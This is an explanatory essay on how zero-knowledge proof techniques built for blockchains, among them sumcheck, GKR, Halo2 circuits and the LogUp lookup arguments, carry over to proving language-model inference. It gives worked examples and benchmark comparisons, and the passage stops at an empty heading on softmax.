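# How far zero-knowledge tools built for blockchains carry over to proving neural network computation

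## Proofs of computation and the tools blockchains paid for

A proof of computation is data that lets one party check that another ran a program correctly, without rerunning it. A zero-knowledge proof does this while keeping some of the program's inputs secret. Theoretical computer scientists worked out both ideas in the 1980s and early 1990s. Over the past decade, companies building blockchains spent heavily on making these proofs fast enough to use, and researchers and start-ups now apply the resulting tools to neural networks.

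Customers of hosted language models have a clear reason to want proofs. They receive only text and, as Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*, cannot tell which model wrote it, whether the company stored the model's weights in fewer bits than it advertised, or whether it cut the answer short. A proof would settle these questions if the company could afford to make one. The usual measure of that cost is the proving overhead, which is the time or cost of proving a computation divided by that of running it, on stated hardware. Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026), in *Jolt Atlas*, put the overhead of general-purpose provers at 100,000 to 1,000,000. Solberg's prover, written for language models, took 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own serving software needed to compute the same tokens. The two figures come from different models and hardware, so the ratio between them is rough, but it runs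 into the thousands.

### A proof for one neuron

The smallest possible neural network is a single neuron, such as one that computes y = 3x + 2. A company owns this neuron and keeps the weight 3 and the constant 2 secret. A customer sends x = 7 and gets back y = 23. The company is the prover, which produces a proof of the computation, and the customer is the verifier, which checks the proof. For a large model, checking the proof takes far less work than doing the computation. Checking would save no work for a single neuron, but the example has the same parts.

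The company first writes the computation as a circuit, which is a series of additions and multiplications: t = w · x, then y = t + b. The witness is all the values the prover must account for, including every intermediate one. Here it is w = 3, b = 2 and t = 21.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, the integers modulo a prime p (or an extension of them). Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division work there much as they do with fractions, but no number outgrows a fixed size. Thaler's textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) illustrates this with p = 17. Modulo 17, the product 21 becomes 4 and the answer 23 becomes 6. That prime is too small for this neuron, because the verifier could not tell an answer of 23 from an answer of 6, and a dishonest company could send either. In practice, provers use primes of between 31 and about 256 bits, according to *Infrastructure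 for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). With the smallest of these primes, sums can again wrap around, because a network adds up thousands of products at a time.

A proof that *some* weights turn 7 into the customer's 23 would be worthless, because 7w + b = 23 has many solutions, including w = 0 and b = 23. The company therefore has to fix its weights beforehand by publishing a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds it to a large body of data. It can later give an opening, a proof of the value that the committed data takes at a chosen point. The company then has to prove that it knows a w and a b that match the published fingerprint and turn 7 into 23.

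Thaler's simplest fingerprint treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at a random point r, modulo a prime p. For the pair (3, 2) the polynomial is 3 + 2r, which at r = 5 gives 13 modulo 17. If the company swaps in the pair (4, 2), the result is 14. The security comes from the random choice of r. Two different polynomials with n coefficients agree on at most n − 1 points, so a random r gives both the same fingerprint with probability at most (n − 1)/p. For a million values and a 31-bit prime, that bound is about 1 in 2,100, which is far too high. Provers that work with small primes therefore draw their random points from a larger extension field. Solberg's prover uses one with about 2^124 elements, which lowers the bound for a million values to less than 1 in 10^31.

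Anyone who knows r in advance can look for other weights with the same fingerprint, such as the pair (8, 1), which also gives 13, so this fingerprint is not yet a commitment. Working commitments add cryptography to prevent this. Some use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes built over an encoded copy of the data. Others add up points on an elliptic curve, each multiplied by one of the data values.

Cryptographers require three properties of the finished system. Completeness means that an honest prover always convinces the verifier. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability. *ZKBoost* (2026), which concerns proofs of training for decision-tree models, lists the stronger form that machine-learning provers typically need, called knowledge soundness. It means that if the verifier accepts, the prover holds a valid witness, whereas ordinary soundness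 guarantees only that one exists. (Most systems in use are technically "arguments", meaning that convincing proofs of false statements exist but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing.) The third property, zero knowledge, means that a proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the weights can stay secret. The model's outputs can still reveal them, though. If the customer sends the neuron a second input, x = 8, and gets the answer 26, they can work out the weight by subtraction.

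In the original protocols, the prover and verifier exchanged messages, and the verifier sent random challenges that the prover could not predict. Thaler explains that a transcript of this exchange cannot convince a third party, who has no way to know that the challenges were unpredictable. The Fiat–Shamir transformation solves this problem by computing each challenge as a hash of the messages so far. The prover can then produce a single file that anyone can check. If the file is short, cryptographers call it a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge).

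### Why blockchains wanted short proofs

A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, each of which checks every transaction by repeating it. This repetition makes computing on the chain expensive, and Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs, charges for it in units called gas. *Zero-knowledge rollups*, a guide on Ethereum's website, describes how an operator can avoid this repetition by running thousands of transactions off the chain, then posting a summary of the new balances along with a proof. For each transaction, the circuit confirms that the sender's account belongs to a Merkle tree of accounts, lowers the balance, hashes the account again to get a new root for the tree, and repeats the procedure for the recipient. A program on the chain checks the proof once, for about 500,000 gas.

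A plain transfer costs 21,000 gas (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Web 4.0*), so one check costs about as much as 24 transfers. Spread over a batch of 1,000 transactions, the check costs 500 gas per transaction. An early thread on Ethereum's research forum, *Is it actually practical to do ECRecover in a snark?*, gives a similar estimate of 650 gas per transaction for the proof. It puts the total at about 1,800 gas per transaction, compared with 18,000 for a token transfer batched without a proof. The tenfold saving attracted investors. Matter Labs, which builds the rollup zkSync, had raised $458 million by November 2022 (Fortune, 2022).

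This spending produced several kinds of tools. General-purpose proof systems can prove any computation written as a circuit. One of them is Halo2, which was written for the cryptocurrency Zcash, and the ZKML and EZKL projects compile neural networks into Halo2 circuits. Lookup arguments prove that every value used in a computation appears in a fixed table, so the prover doesn't have to express awkward functions as arithmetic. STARKs are proofs that use hash functions instead of elliptic curves, so they don't need the large primes that curves require. Their developers moved from 64-bit to 31-bit primes, whose field elements fit in one machine word.

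A zkVM spares developers the tedious work of writing circuits. It is a virtual machine that proves an ordinary compiled program ran correctly, and it calls special-purpose proving circuits, known as precompiles, for operations that are otherwise slow to prove, such as hashing. Succinct Labs raised $55 million for its zkVM, SP1, and a network of machines to run it, according to The Block's *Paradigm leads $55 million round in ZK proofs startup Succinct Labs*. The GPU libraries sppark and ICICLE, along with several chip designs, speed up the two operations that take up most of the time in many blockchain provers. These are multi-scalar multiplication (MSM), the weighted sum of curve points used in elliptic-curve commitments, and the number-theoretic transform (NTT), the finite-field counterpart of the fast Fourier transform.

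### The two workloads

| | A batch of blockchain transactions | A request to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Main operations | Hashing, signature checks, balance updates | Matrix products, with non-linear functions between them |
| Numbers | Exact integers | Floating-point numbers, often of 8 or 16 bits |
| Control flow | Branches that depend on the data | A fixed graph that repeats the same layer shapes |
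| Data that stays the same | Little, since balances change with every batch | The weights, often billions of numbers |
| Secret data | Usually none | Often the weights |
| Verifier | A program on the chain that pays for every step | A customer's or auditor's computer |

A neural network's control flow is easier to prove than an ordinary program's. For an ordinary program, a zkVM has to show that each instruction followed the right predecessor and that every read from a register or memory returned the value last written there. In a network, as Benno and colleagues stress, each operation reads and writes blocks of numbers in a pattern that the prover knows in advance, so most of these checks are unnecessary. The weights are also fixed, so the company can commit to them once and reuse the commitment for every request.

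Floating-point arithmetic is harder to handle because its results change with the order in which a chip adds numbers and with how many requests it processes at once. A floating-point model is therefore not one fixed function that a proof could cover. Developers first have to build an integer model, a version of the network that uses only exact integer arithmetic.

Secrecy also matters more in proving neural network computation than it does on a blockchain. Most rollups use proofs to show that the operator computed correctly, not to keep data private, as the rollup company StarkWare says in *Zero knowledge proofs for scaling blockchains*. Thaler's book treats zero knowledge as something designers can add at the end. But a company with closed weights cannot leave it out. Solberg's prover lacks zero knowledge, and Solberg calculates that a system of this kind that reopens the same committed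 weights for each proof would leak them after about 20,000 proofs.

The demand that shaped blockchain proofs most was that they be small and quick to check. This matters less for an AI customer, who can check a proof on an ordinary computer. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB and takes one processor core 19 seconds to check, which an auditor can accept. Just posting the file on Ethereum would use about 2.3 billion gas at the rollup guide's rate of 16 gas per non-zero byte, more than 100,000 plain transfers would use.

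### Ideas older than blockchains

Much of the proof technology that suits neural networks predates Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined zero-knowledge proofs in the mid-1980s. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced sumcheck, an interactive protocol that reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about one random point, in about 1990. GKR, from 2008, chains sumchecks backward through a layered computation, from output to input. In 2013 Thaler published a sumcheck protocol specialized for matrix multiplication. These were results in complexity theory about what a weak verifier can learn from a powerful prover it does not trust, and they remained theoretical for a long time. By Thaler's account, naive implementations would have taken the prover trillions of years on even very short computations. Thaler told Fortune (2023) that cloud computing gave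 people a practical reason to care about such proofs, because they had begun to rely on answers from other people's machines.

Blockchain developers at first made little use of sumcheck and GKR. ChainSafe, a blockchain engineering firm, writes that the field largely ignored GKR in favour of simpler designs based on polynomials in one variable. The essay *Sumcheck, MLEs and GKR* gives a likely reason, though its author only suspects it: developers compared protocols mainly by proof size, and sumcheck proofs are not particularly small. This preference made sense where each byte of a proof cost money to verify. It weakened once developers could routinely wrap a large proof in a small one, which proves that the large proof passes its check.

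Neural-network provers descend from two lines of work, the theory of interactive proofs and the tools built for blockchains. *VeriLoRA* (2025), in its survey of earlier systems, mentions SafetyNets, which checked networks with interactive proofs and hid nothing. It also credits ZKML with the first end-to-end zero-knowledge proof of the language model GPT-2. That proof used Halo2's lookups, which came from blockchain work. Sumcheck and GKR did not originate with blockchain funding, but that funding paid for much of the fast, tested code that now runs them. Lookup arguments are more plausibly a product of the blockchain years, since Solberg dates their start to Plookup, a 2020 protocol.

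### Reused, adapted or of little use

Whether a blockchain tool carries over depends on the prover, and there are three possible outcomes. In the first, a neural-network prover reuses the tool as it stands, changing only its settings. For example, Solberg's prover does its arithmetic with KoalaBear, one of the 31-bit primes that STARK developers adopted for speed.

A tool is adapted if developers kept its idea but had to change the protocol or rewrite the code. The lookup argument LogUp is reliable only when the number of lookups is below the prime used for its arithmetic. A 16,384-token request to the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups, while the KoalaBear prime is about 2.1 billion. Solberg therefore had to split the lookups into chunks, each with its own count of how often the computation uses each table entry.

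A tool is of little use for neural networks if it solves a problem they do not have or speeds up work that takes a small share of the proving time. A zkVM's machinery for tracking processor registers is an example of the first kind. Benno and colleagues derived Jolt Atlas from the zkVM Jolt and dropped the registers because a network's graph has none.

The best evidence for any of these verdicts is a complete proof of a real model. A fast time for one operation is weaker evidence, but it is often the only evidence available for hardware. Of twenty representative accelerators that Xia, Xu and Wang reviewed, only three came with any machine learning results, all on convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images. They also timed zkLLM, a prover for language models, on a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1,024-token prompt. Opening commitments took longer than any other step, at 35.9%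 of the total time, so a chip that reduced that time to zero would make the whole proof at most 1.56 times faster.

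## Proving matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplication of large matrices. To multiply two n × n matrices, the schoolbook method computes each of the n² entries in the result as a sum of n products, so it takes n³ multiplications. For n = 4,096, that is about 6.9 × 10^10 multiplications, although each matrix has only about 1.7 × 10^7 entries.

A general circuit needs a gate for every one of these multiplications, and the prover has to account for each one's output. Stored as 256-bit numbers, the outputs for this one product would fill 2.2 terabytes. They would also fit badly into Halo2, which lays out the witness as a grid of rows and columns. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) relied on a public setup that covers 2^28 rows, so a circuit for this product would have to pack 256 multiplications into every row. The prover then runs number-theoretic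 transforms and multi-scalar multiplications over the columns. Halo2 has no native way to exploit the structure of a matrix product, as Benno and colleagues point out, so the prover has to do this work for nearly all of those cells.

Most of this work is avoidable, because a matrix product is much easier to check than to compute.

### Freivalds' check

Rūsiņš Freivalds found the simplest check in the 1970s. To test whether C = AB for n × n matrices, the verifier picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or 3n² multiplications of numbers. For n = 4,096 that is about 5 × 10^7, some 1,400 times fewer than computing AB directly.

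The product of A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. To check this with x = (1, 2), the verifier computes Bx = (17, 23) and then A(Bx) = (63, 143), which matches Cx. If a dishonest prover changes the 50 to 51, Cx becomes (63, 145) and the check fails. A wrong matrix can still pass for some choices of x, such as (1, 0) here, which multiplies the changed entry by 0. When the verifier draws the entries of x at random from a field of p elements, this happens with probability at most 1/p.

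Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have all three matrices. In a neural network, B usually holds secret weights, and A and C are intermediate results that the customer never sees. Even without secrets, the prover would have to send too much data. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) illustrates this with the example of raising a matrix to a high power by repeated squaring, where Freivalds' check requires the prover to send every intermediate matrix. Thaler's protocol avoids this by replacing each matrix with its value at one random point.

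### Multilinear extensions

A matrix has entries only at whole-numbered rows and columns, so it must first become a function with a value everywhere. If the rows and columns are numbered from 0 in binary, each entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a 24-bit address, with 12 bits for the row and 12 for the column. The multilinear extension of the matrix is the only polynomial in 24 variables that gives the right entry at every address and never raises a variable to a power above one.

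To evaluate it at a point r, the prover adds up all the entries, each multiplied by a weight. The weight for an entry is a product with one factor per bit of its address: r_j if bit j is 1, and 1 − r_j if it is 0. For the 2 × 2 matrix A, with one bit for the row (x) and one for the column (y), this gives

A(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)·1 + (1 − x)y·2 + x(1 − y)·3 + xy·4 = 1 + 2x + y.

The same steps give B(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y and C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy. Setting x = 1 and y = 1 in C gives the entry 50, but C can also be evaluated at x = 2 and y = 3, even though the matrix has no such row or column.

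These extra points make errors easy to detect. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree d agree at a random point with probability at most d/p. One wrong entry among 1.7 × 10^7 therefore changes the extension at all but at most a fraction 24/p of its points, so the verifier can compare two matrices by comparing their extensions at one random point.

### Thaler's protocol

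Thaler's protocol rests on one identity:

C(r₁, r₂) = Σ_b A(r₁, b) · B(b, r₂),

where b runs over the n real addresses. If r₁ and r₂ are real addresses too, this is just the definition of a matrix product. Both sides are multilinear in r₁ and r₂, and only one multilinear polynomial can take a given set of values at all the real addresses, so the two sides must be equal everywhere.

The verifier picks r₁ and r₂ at random and evaluates the claimed product at (r₁, r₂). The prover then uses sumcheck to show that the sum on the right has the same value. In general, sumcheck verifies a claimed sum of a polynomial g(b₁, …, b_v) over all 2^v settings of v bits. In the first round, the prover leaves b₁ as a variable X, sums over all the other bits, and sends the resulting polynomial s₁(X). The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) equals the claimed total, then replies with a random number ρ₁. Now the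 prover has to show that s₁(ρ₁) is the sum of g(ρ₁, b₂, …, b_v) over the remaining bits, which has half as many terms. After v rounds, the only claim left to check is the value of g at one random point.

For a matrix product, g(b) is A(r₁, b) · B(b, r₂). It has degree 2 in each variable, so the prover can describe each round's polynomial with three numbers. Proving a 4,096 × 4,096 product takes 12 rounds and 36 numbers in total.

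In the 2 × 2 example, b has only one bit, so one round is enough. Suppose the prime is large enough that nothing wraps around.

1. The verifier picks r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 3 and computes C(2, 3) = 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100.
2. The prover sends s(X) = A(2, X) · B(X, 3) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X².
3. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier picks r₃ = 4 and computes s(4) = 144.
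5. The verifier checks this against the matrices: A(2, 4) = 9, B(4, 3) = 16, and 9 × 16 = 144.

Now suppose the prover reports 51 instead of 50. The extension of the false matrix is 19 + 24x + 3y + 5xy, which equals 106 at (2, 3). The honest polynomial adds up to 100, so it fails in step 3. The prover could instead send a false polynomial that adds up to 106, such as 43 + 18X + 2X². But at X = 4 this polynomial gives 147 and the matrices give 144, so the proof still fails.

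The prover must send its polynomial before it learns r₃. If it knew in advance that r₃ would be 4, it could send 40 + 26X, whose values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 106 and which equals 144 at X = 4, so the false matrix would pass. Otherwise it has to guess, and two different quadratics agree on at most two points. For n = 4,096, the total chance of error over both stages is at most 48/p, or about 1 in 5 × 10^16 for the prime 2^61 − 1, which Thaler used.

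### What the prover pays

The prover needs the values A(r₁, b) and B(b, r₂) for every address b. Each A(r₁, b) is a weighted sum of one column of A, and each B(b, r₂) is a weighted sum of one row of B, so computing them all takes work proportional to n². The rounds add little work because the number of terms halves each time. If an ordinary program multiplies the matrices in time T(n), Thaler's prover takes T(n) plus time proportional to n². The prover can use any method to find the product, since the proof doesn't involve the n³ individual multiplications.

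In Thaler's test on 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, multiplication took 18.23 seconds and the proof added 0.13 seconds, or 0.7%. Verification took 2.89 seconds. Thaler timed a naive, sequential multiplication, so this result does not carry over directly to a modern AI service. GPUs multiply 8- and 16-bit numbers on dedicated circuits called tensor cores. According to Xia and colleagues, provers did not use these circuits until very recently. Multiplication has therefore sped up far more than the field arithmetic in the proof.

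How much work the proof adds, relative to the multiplication itself, also depends on the shape of the matrices. In a language model, the left-hand matrix has one row per token and the right-hand one holds the weights. Multiplying s tokens by an n × n weight matrix takes s·n² multiplications, while the table for the weights takes work proportional to n² regardless of the number of tokens. With thousands of tokens, the proof takes little work compared with the multiplication. With one token it takes at least as much, so proving a reply one token at a time would lose most of the protocol's advantage. Recent systems instead prove a whole generated sequence at once.

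### Chaining the layers with GKR

In the worked example, the verifier knew A and B and could check directly that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16. In a network, B would hold the weights, and the prover would open the commitment to them to show that B(4, 3) = 16. A would be the previous layer's output. The claim that A(2, 4) = 9 has the same form as the claim that C(2, 3) = 100, so the prover and verifier can run the protocol again on that layer. They continue until they reach the network's input, which the verifier knows. The prover never sends any of the matrices in between.

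GKR, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, applies this backward chain to any circuit that comes in layers. Let V_i(z) be the value of gate z in layer i, with layer 1 as the output. Each gate adds or multiplies two gates of layer i + 1, so

V_i(z) = Σ_{b,c} [ add_i(z, b, c) · (V_{i+1}(b) + V_{i+1}(c)) + mult_i(z, b, c) · V_{i+1}(b) · V_{i+1}(c) ].

Here add_i(z, b, c) is 1 if gate z adds the outputs of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise, and mult_i does the same for multiplication. Once the prover and verifier replace all these functions with their multilinear extensions, z can be a random point. Sumcheck then reduces a claim about layer i to claims about layer i + 1 at two random points. To stop the number of claims from doubling at every layer, the verifier can draw two random weights and ask the prover to prove the weighted sum of both claims in the next sumcheck.

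In a direct implementation of GKR, the prover's running time grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of gates. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler cut this to slightly more than linear in 2012, and Thaler's 2013 paper made it linear for circuits with regular wiring. That prover took less than 10 times as long as a C++ program that only evaluated the circuit. But a circuit for multiplying two n × n matrices has about n³ gates, so neural-network provers use Thaler's matrix protocol for the matrix products and GKR for the other additions and multiplications.

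*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness of plain GKR. Each gate can read only from the layer just before it. The weights enter with the input, so the circuit has to copy them through each layer until the one that uses them. zkCNN, a 2021 prover for image-recognition networks, avoids this copying by also letting gates read directly from the input.

A network's fixed control flow also favours GKR. Thaler cites a comparison that found GKR significantly more efficient than the argument system Zaatar for programs with simple control flow. Zaatar suited programs with more complicated control flow.

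### Attention

Most matrix multiplications in a language model are between a request's data and fixed weights. Attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, also multiplies pairs of matrices that both depend on the request. The model computes matrices of queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V) from its input. It multiplies Q by the transpose of K to get a score for every pair of tokens, turns each row of scores into proportions with the softmax function, and multiplies the proportions by V.

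*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proves both of attention's matrix products with the matrix version of sumcheck, so attention needs no new protocol for multiplication, but the prover has more claims to track. The first product leaves claims about Q and K, and the second leaves a claim about V. Because all three matrices come from the same input, the prover ends up with claims about that input at several random points and has to merge them before working back to earlier parts of the network.

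The larger problem is the size of the score matrix. Doubling the number of tokens doubles the work of the weight products but nearly quadruples the number of scores. Sumcheck spares the prover the small multiplications behind each score, but the prover must still process every score because each one goes through rounding and softmax. A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so each attention head (one of several copies of the mechanism in a layer) has s(s + 1)/2 scores for s tokens. That is 528 scores for 32 tokens and about 2.1 million for 2,048, or nearly 4,000 times as many scores for a prompt 64 times as long.

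Measurements agree with this count. Sun and colleagues timed proofs of one layer's attention in models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and found that input length had a large effect on proving time and model size had a smaller one. Solberg estimates that attention makes up about half the work of a proof at 16,384 tokens.

### From compilers to sumcheck provers

Compilers that produce Halo2 circuits were the first tools that could prove a language model. ZKML searches for the most efficient circuit layout, since different layouts of the same operation can change performance by a factor of 24. The largest model that Chen and colleagues could prove with less than 1 terabyte of memory was a distilled (smaller) version of GPT-2. *NanoZK* (2026) gives ZKML's proving time as about an hour on a CPU and describes EZKL as limited to small models.

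Provers built on sumcheck developed alongside these compilers. zkCNN added a sumcheck protocol for convolutions, the sliding-window products used in image networks, and proved networks the size of the image classifier VGG in under two minutes. zkLLM applied the approach to language models and ran the prover on a GPU. It proved one pass of Llama-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100. The proof was 188 kB and took 3.95 seconds to check. The one-time commitment to the weights took another 986 seconds.

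zkGPT allows the most direct comparison between the two approaches, because Qu and colleagues ran ZKML on their own 16-core Xeon server. ZKML took 4,026 seconds to prove GPT-2 and zkGPT took 21.8, which makes zkGPT 185 times as fast. The change of proof system accounts for most of the difference. With the same 32 threads but without its special optimizations, zkGPT took 52.3 seconds, which is already 77 times as fast as ZKML. Qu and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to avoiding the Fourier transforms that Halo2 and its relatives depend on. The test says little about long prompts, however. They do not state the input length, but the sizes of their matrices imply only 32 tokens.

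| System | Approach | Model | Input length | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | Halo2 circuit | GPT-2 | Apparently 32 tokens | 16-core Xeon 6126 | 4,026 s | 7.8 kB | Qu and colleagues |
| zkGPT | Sumcheck and GKR | GPT-2 | Apparently 32 tokens | 16-core Xeon 6126 | 21.8 s | 101 kB | Qu and colleagues |
| zkLLM | Sumcheck | GPT-2 | Apparently 32 tokens | One A100 | 15.8 s | 126 kB | Qu and colleagues |
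| zkLLM | Sumcheck | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 803 s | 188 kB | Sun and colleagues |
| Sable | Sumcheck | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | Solberg |

The Halo2 proof is the smallest in the table, as expected of a system designed for blockchains. Later provers are much faster than the early sumcheck systems. Solberg's Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, although some of that gain comes from a newer GPU.

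Developers who want to keep a blockchain proof system can instead change the circuit. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) does this with Kimchi, a relative of Halo2 from the Mina blockchain, using a technique from zkVC, an earlier system. After the prover has fixed the matrices, the circuit receives a random number z, multiplies each entry of the product by a different power of z, and adds up the results. For the 2 × 2 example with z = 2, this gives 19 + 2·22 + 4·43 + 8·50 = 635. The circuit can get the same number from A and B by combining the columns of A into 13 and 18 and the rows of B into 17 and 23. It then computes 13·17 + 18·23 = 635, which takes only two multiplications between values from A and values from B.

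For n = 4,096, this cuts the number of constraints by a factor of about 2,000, from roughly n³ to roughly 2n². It successfully adapts a blockchain tool, but the circuit still has to contain every entry of both matrices, while Thaler's protocol needs no gates for the product.

In zkGPT, Qu and colleagues speed up Thaler's protocol further. The proofs work with field elements of about 254 bits, but the entries of GPT-2's matrices are integers of at most about 16 bits, so they can replace most of the multiplications in the prover's tables with additions of precomputed values. They also skip the zeros that pad each matrix to a power of two, which make up 44% of a padded 3,072 × 768 matrix. On a single thread, these changes cut the time for all of GPT-2's weight products from 9.8 seconds to 1.5. In the full 32-thread proof, lookups for rounding and non-linear functions took 12.1 of the 21.8 seconds.

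## Lookup arguments for non-linear layers

The lookups that dominate zkGPT's proof cover the steps that sumcheck handles poorly, which are rounding, softmax, activation functions and normalization. The activation function ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, and GELU and SiLU are smoother versions of it. Normalization divides a row of numbers by their typical size, so that later layers don't receive very large or very small values. All these steps take a chip little time compared with matrix products, but they can take up most of a prover's time.

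### Why ReLU is expensive in a finite field

A chip computes ReLU by checking a number's sign, but numbers in a finite field have no sign. Modulo 17, for example, −1 and 16 are the same number. The upper half of the field can represent negative numbers by convention, but the prover then has to prove which half a number is in, using only additions and multiplications.

A polynomial that computes ReLU on 16-bit inputs would have degree at least 32,769, because it would have to equal 0 at all 32,769 inputs from −32,768 to 0 without being 0 everywhere. The usual alternative is to split the input x into bits. The prover supplies 16 bits, proves that each bit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, proves that together they represent x + 32,768, and multiplies x by the top bit, which is 1 only if x is not negative. Each ReLU takes about 18 constraints and adds 16 bits to the witness.

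GELU, the exponential in softmax, and the reciprocal square root in normalization are harder still, because no polynomial matches them exactly. Low-degree approximations lose accuracy, and high-degree ones need many multiplications.

A lookup table avoids the arithmetic for a non-linear function. Developers compute the function in advance for every allowed input, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used is a row of the table. *NanoZK* uses tables of 65,536 rows, one for each 16-bit input. Its GELU table has a mean relative error of 0.026%, and using tables for all the non-linear functions changed the models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, by less than 0.0001.

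### Plookup and LogUp

Blockchain developers first met this problem in hash functions. SHA-256 uses bitwise operations such as XOR, so a circuit has to split every word into bits. *plookup* (Gabizon and Williamson, 2020) made lookup tables a practical alternative. Its prover merges the lookups and the table into one sorted list, then proves that each step in the list either repeats a value or moves to the next row of the table. A value from outside the table would break this pattern. *RFC*, the design document for adopting Plookup in Mina's Kimchi, included only one table, for XOR.

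Sorted lists became a burden in zkVMs, which have to prove that the numbers in a long execution record are valid machine words. Haböck notes in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives* (2023) that the arithmetic unit of one such system, Polygon's System Zero, had about 70 columns that all needed the same range check. Haböck's protocol, LogUp, which first appeared in 2022, replaces the sorted lists with a single column that counts how often each table row is looked up. By Haböck's operation count, this makes lookups from 20 columns more than 3.9 times as fast as Plookup's method when the prover commits with a 256-bit elliptic curve.

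To derive LogUp, call the lookups f₁, …, f_N and the table rows t₁, …, t_M, and let m_j be the number of lookups equal to t_j. If every lookup is in the table, the two lists give the same polynomial:

Π_i (X − f_i) = Π_j (X − t_j)^(m_j).

The exponents make this equation costly to prove. Haböck removes them by taking the logarithmic derivative of both sides, which is the derivative of a polynomial divided by the polynomial itself. By the product rule, the logarithmic derivative of a product is the sum of the logarithmic derivatives of its factors, and for (X − t)^m it is m/(X − t). This gives

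Σ_i 1/(X − f_i) = Σ_j m_j/(X − t_j).

The identity also detects lookups of values that are not in the table. Suppose k lookups use such a value, a. Multiplying both sides by X − a and setting X = a leaves k on the left and 0 on the right, so the two sides can't be the same function unless k is 0 modulo p.

### A five-row example

For example, a network might look up −1, 2 and 2 in a ReLU table for the inputs −2 to 2. Each lookup must match a table row in both input x and output y, so the prover combines the two into one number, x + βy, where the verifier picks β at random. With β = 10, the lookups (−1, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 2) become −1, 22 and 22. The verifier then picks a second random number, X, say 24.

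| Input | Output | Combined value | Times used | Term at X = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0/26 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1/25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/24 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0/13 |
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 2/2 |

The table's terms add up to 26/25. The lookups give 1/25 + 1/2 + 1/2, which is also 26/25. (In a finite field each fraction is a whole number modulo p, but the equality is the same.)

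Suppose the prover claims that ReLU(−1) is 1. The combined value is 9, which is not in the table, and the lookups add up to 1/15 + 1 = 16/15. If the prover knew that X would be 24, it could still pass by reporting a count of 5/3 for the −1 row, since 5/3 divided by 25 is 1/15 and a finite field allows fractional counts. With that count the two sides agree only at X = 24, so the prover has to commit to its counts before it learns X. It also has to commit to its lookups before it learns β. Otherwise it could claim that ReLU(12) is 1, because 12 + 10 = 22 matches the row for 2.

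A false claim can still pass by chance. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for auditing how a language model was trained, bounds the probability for D lookups, N rows and a field of size |F|. A false pair combines to the same number as some row with probability at most DN/|F|, and the two sides agree at a random X with probability at most (D + N)/|F|.

### Fewer commitments and larger tables

Circuits can't divide directly, so in the first version of LogUp, the prover committed to the value of every fraction in extra columns and proved each one correct. *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR* (Papini and Haböck, 2023) removed these columns. Papini and Haböck worked for StarkWare and Polygon, whose provers had many columns to look up and spent computation on every value they committed to.

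Their circuit adds the fractions in pairs and keeps numerators and denominators separate, using a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/bd. In the example, the lookup side starts with 1/25, 1/2, 1/2 and a padding value of 0/1. The first layer of additions gives 27/50 and 1/2, and the second gives 104/100, or 26/25. GKR works backward from this total to the original lookups, so the prover commits to only one new column, which holds the counts.

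The change raises the arithmetic from about 19 field multiplications per lookup to 43. This is worthwhile because it reduces the number of commitments, and committing to a single number with an elliptic curve takes as much computation as several hundred multiplications. Papini and Haböck expected an advantage of at least ten times with elliptic-curve commitments and two to ten times with hash-based ones, although they based these figures on operation counts, not timings.

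They took the idea of using GKR from Lasso, which Setty, Thaler and Wahby had published earlier in 2023. Lasso addressed a different limit, the size of the table. According to *Lookup Singularity via MMR*, a thread on Ethereum's research forum, the researcher Barry Whitehat coined the phrase "lookup singularity" for how far lookups might improve proofs. A zkVM built on this idea would look up the result of every instruction. But a table for an instruction on two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 rows, and a Plookup or LogUp prover has to process every row.

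Lasso relies on structure in the table. For example, the bitwise AND of two 32-bit numbers consists of four ANDs on 8-bit pieces, and a table for one piece has only 65,536 rows. The prover looks up the four pieces and combines the results, without anyone building the large table. Jolt builds on this approach, and Jolt Atlas builds on Jolt.

### Softmax in table steps

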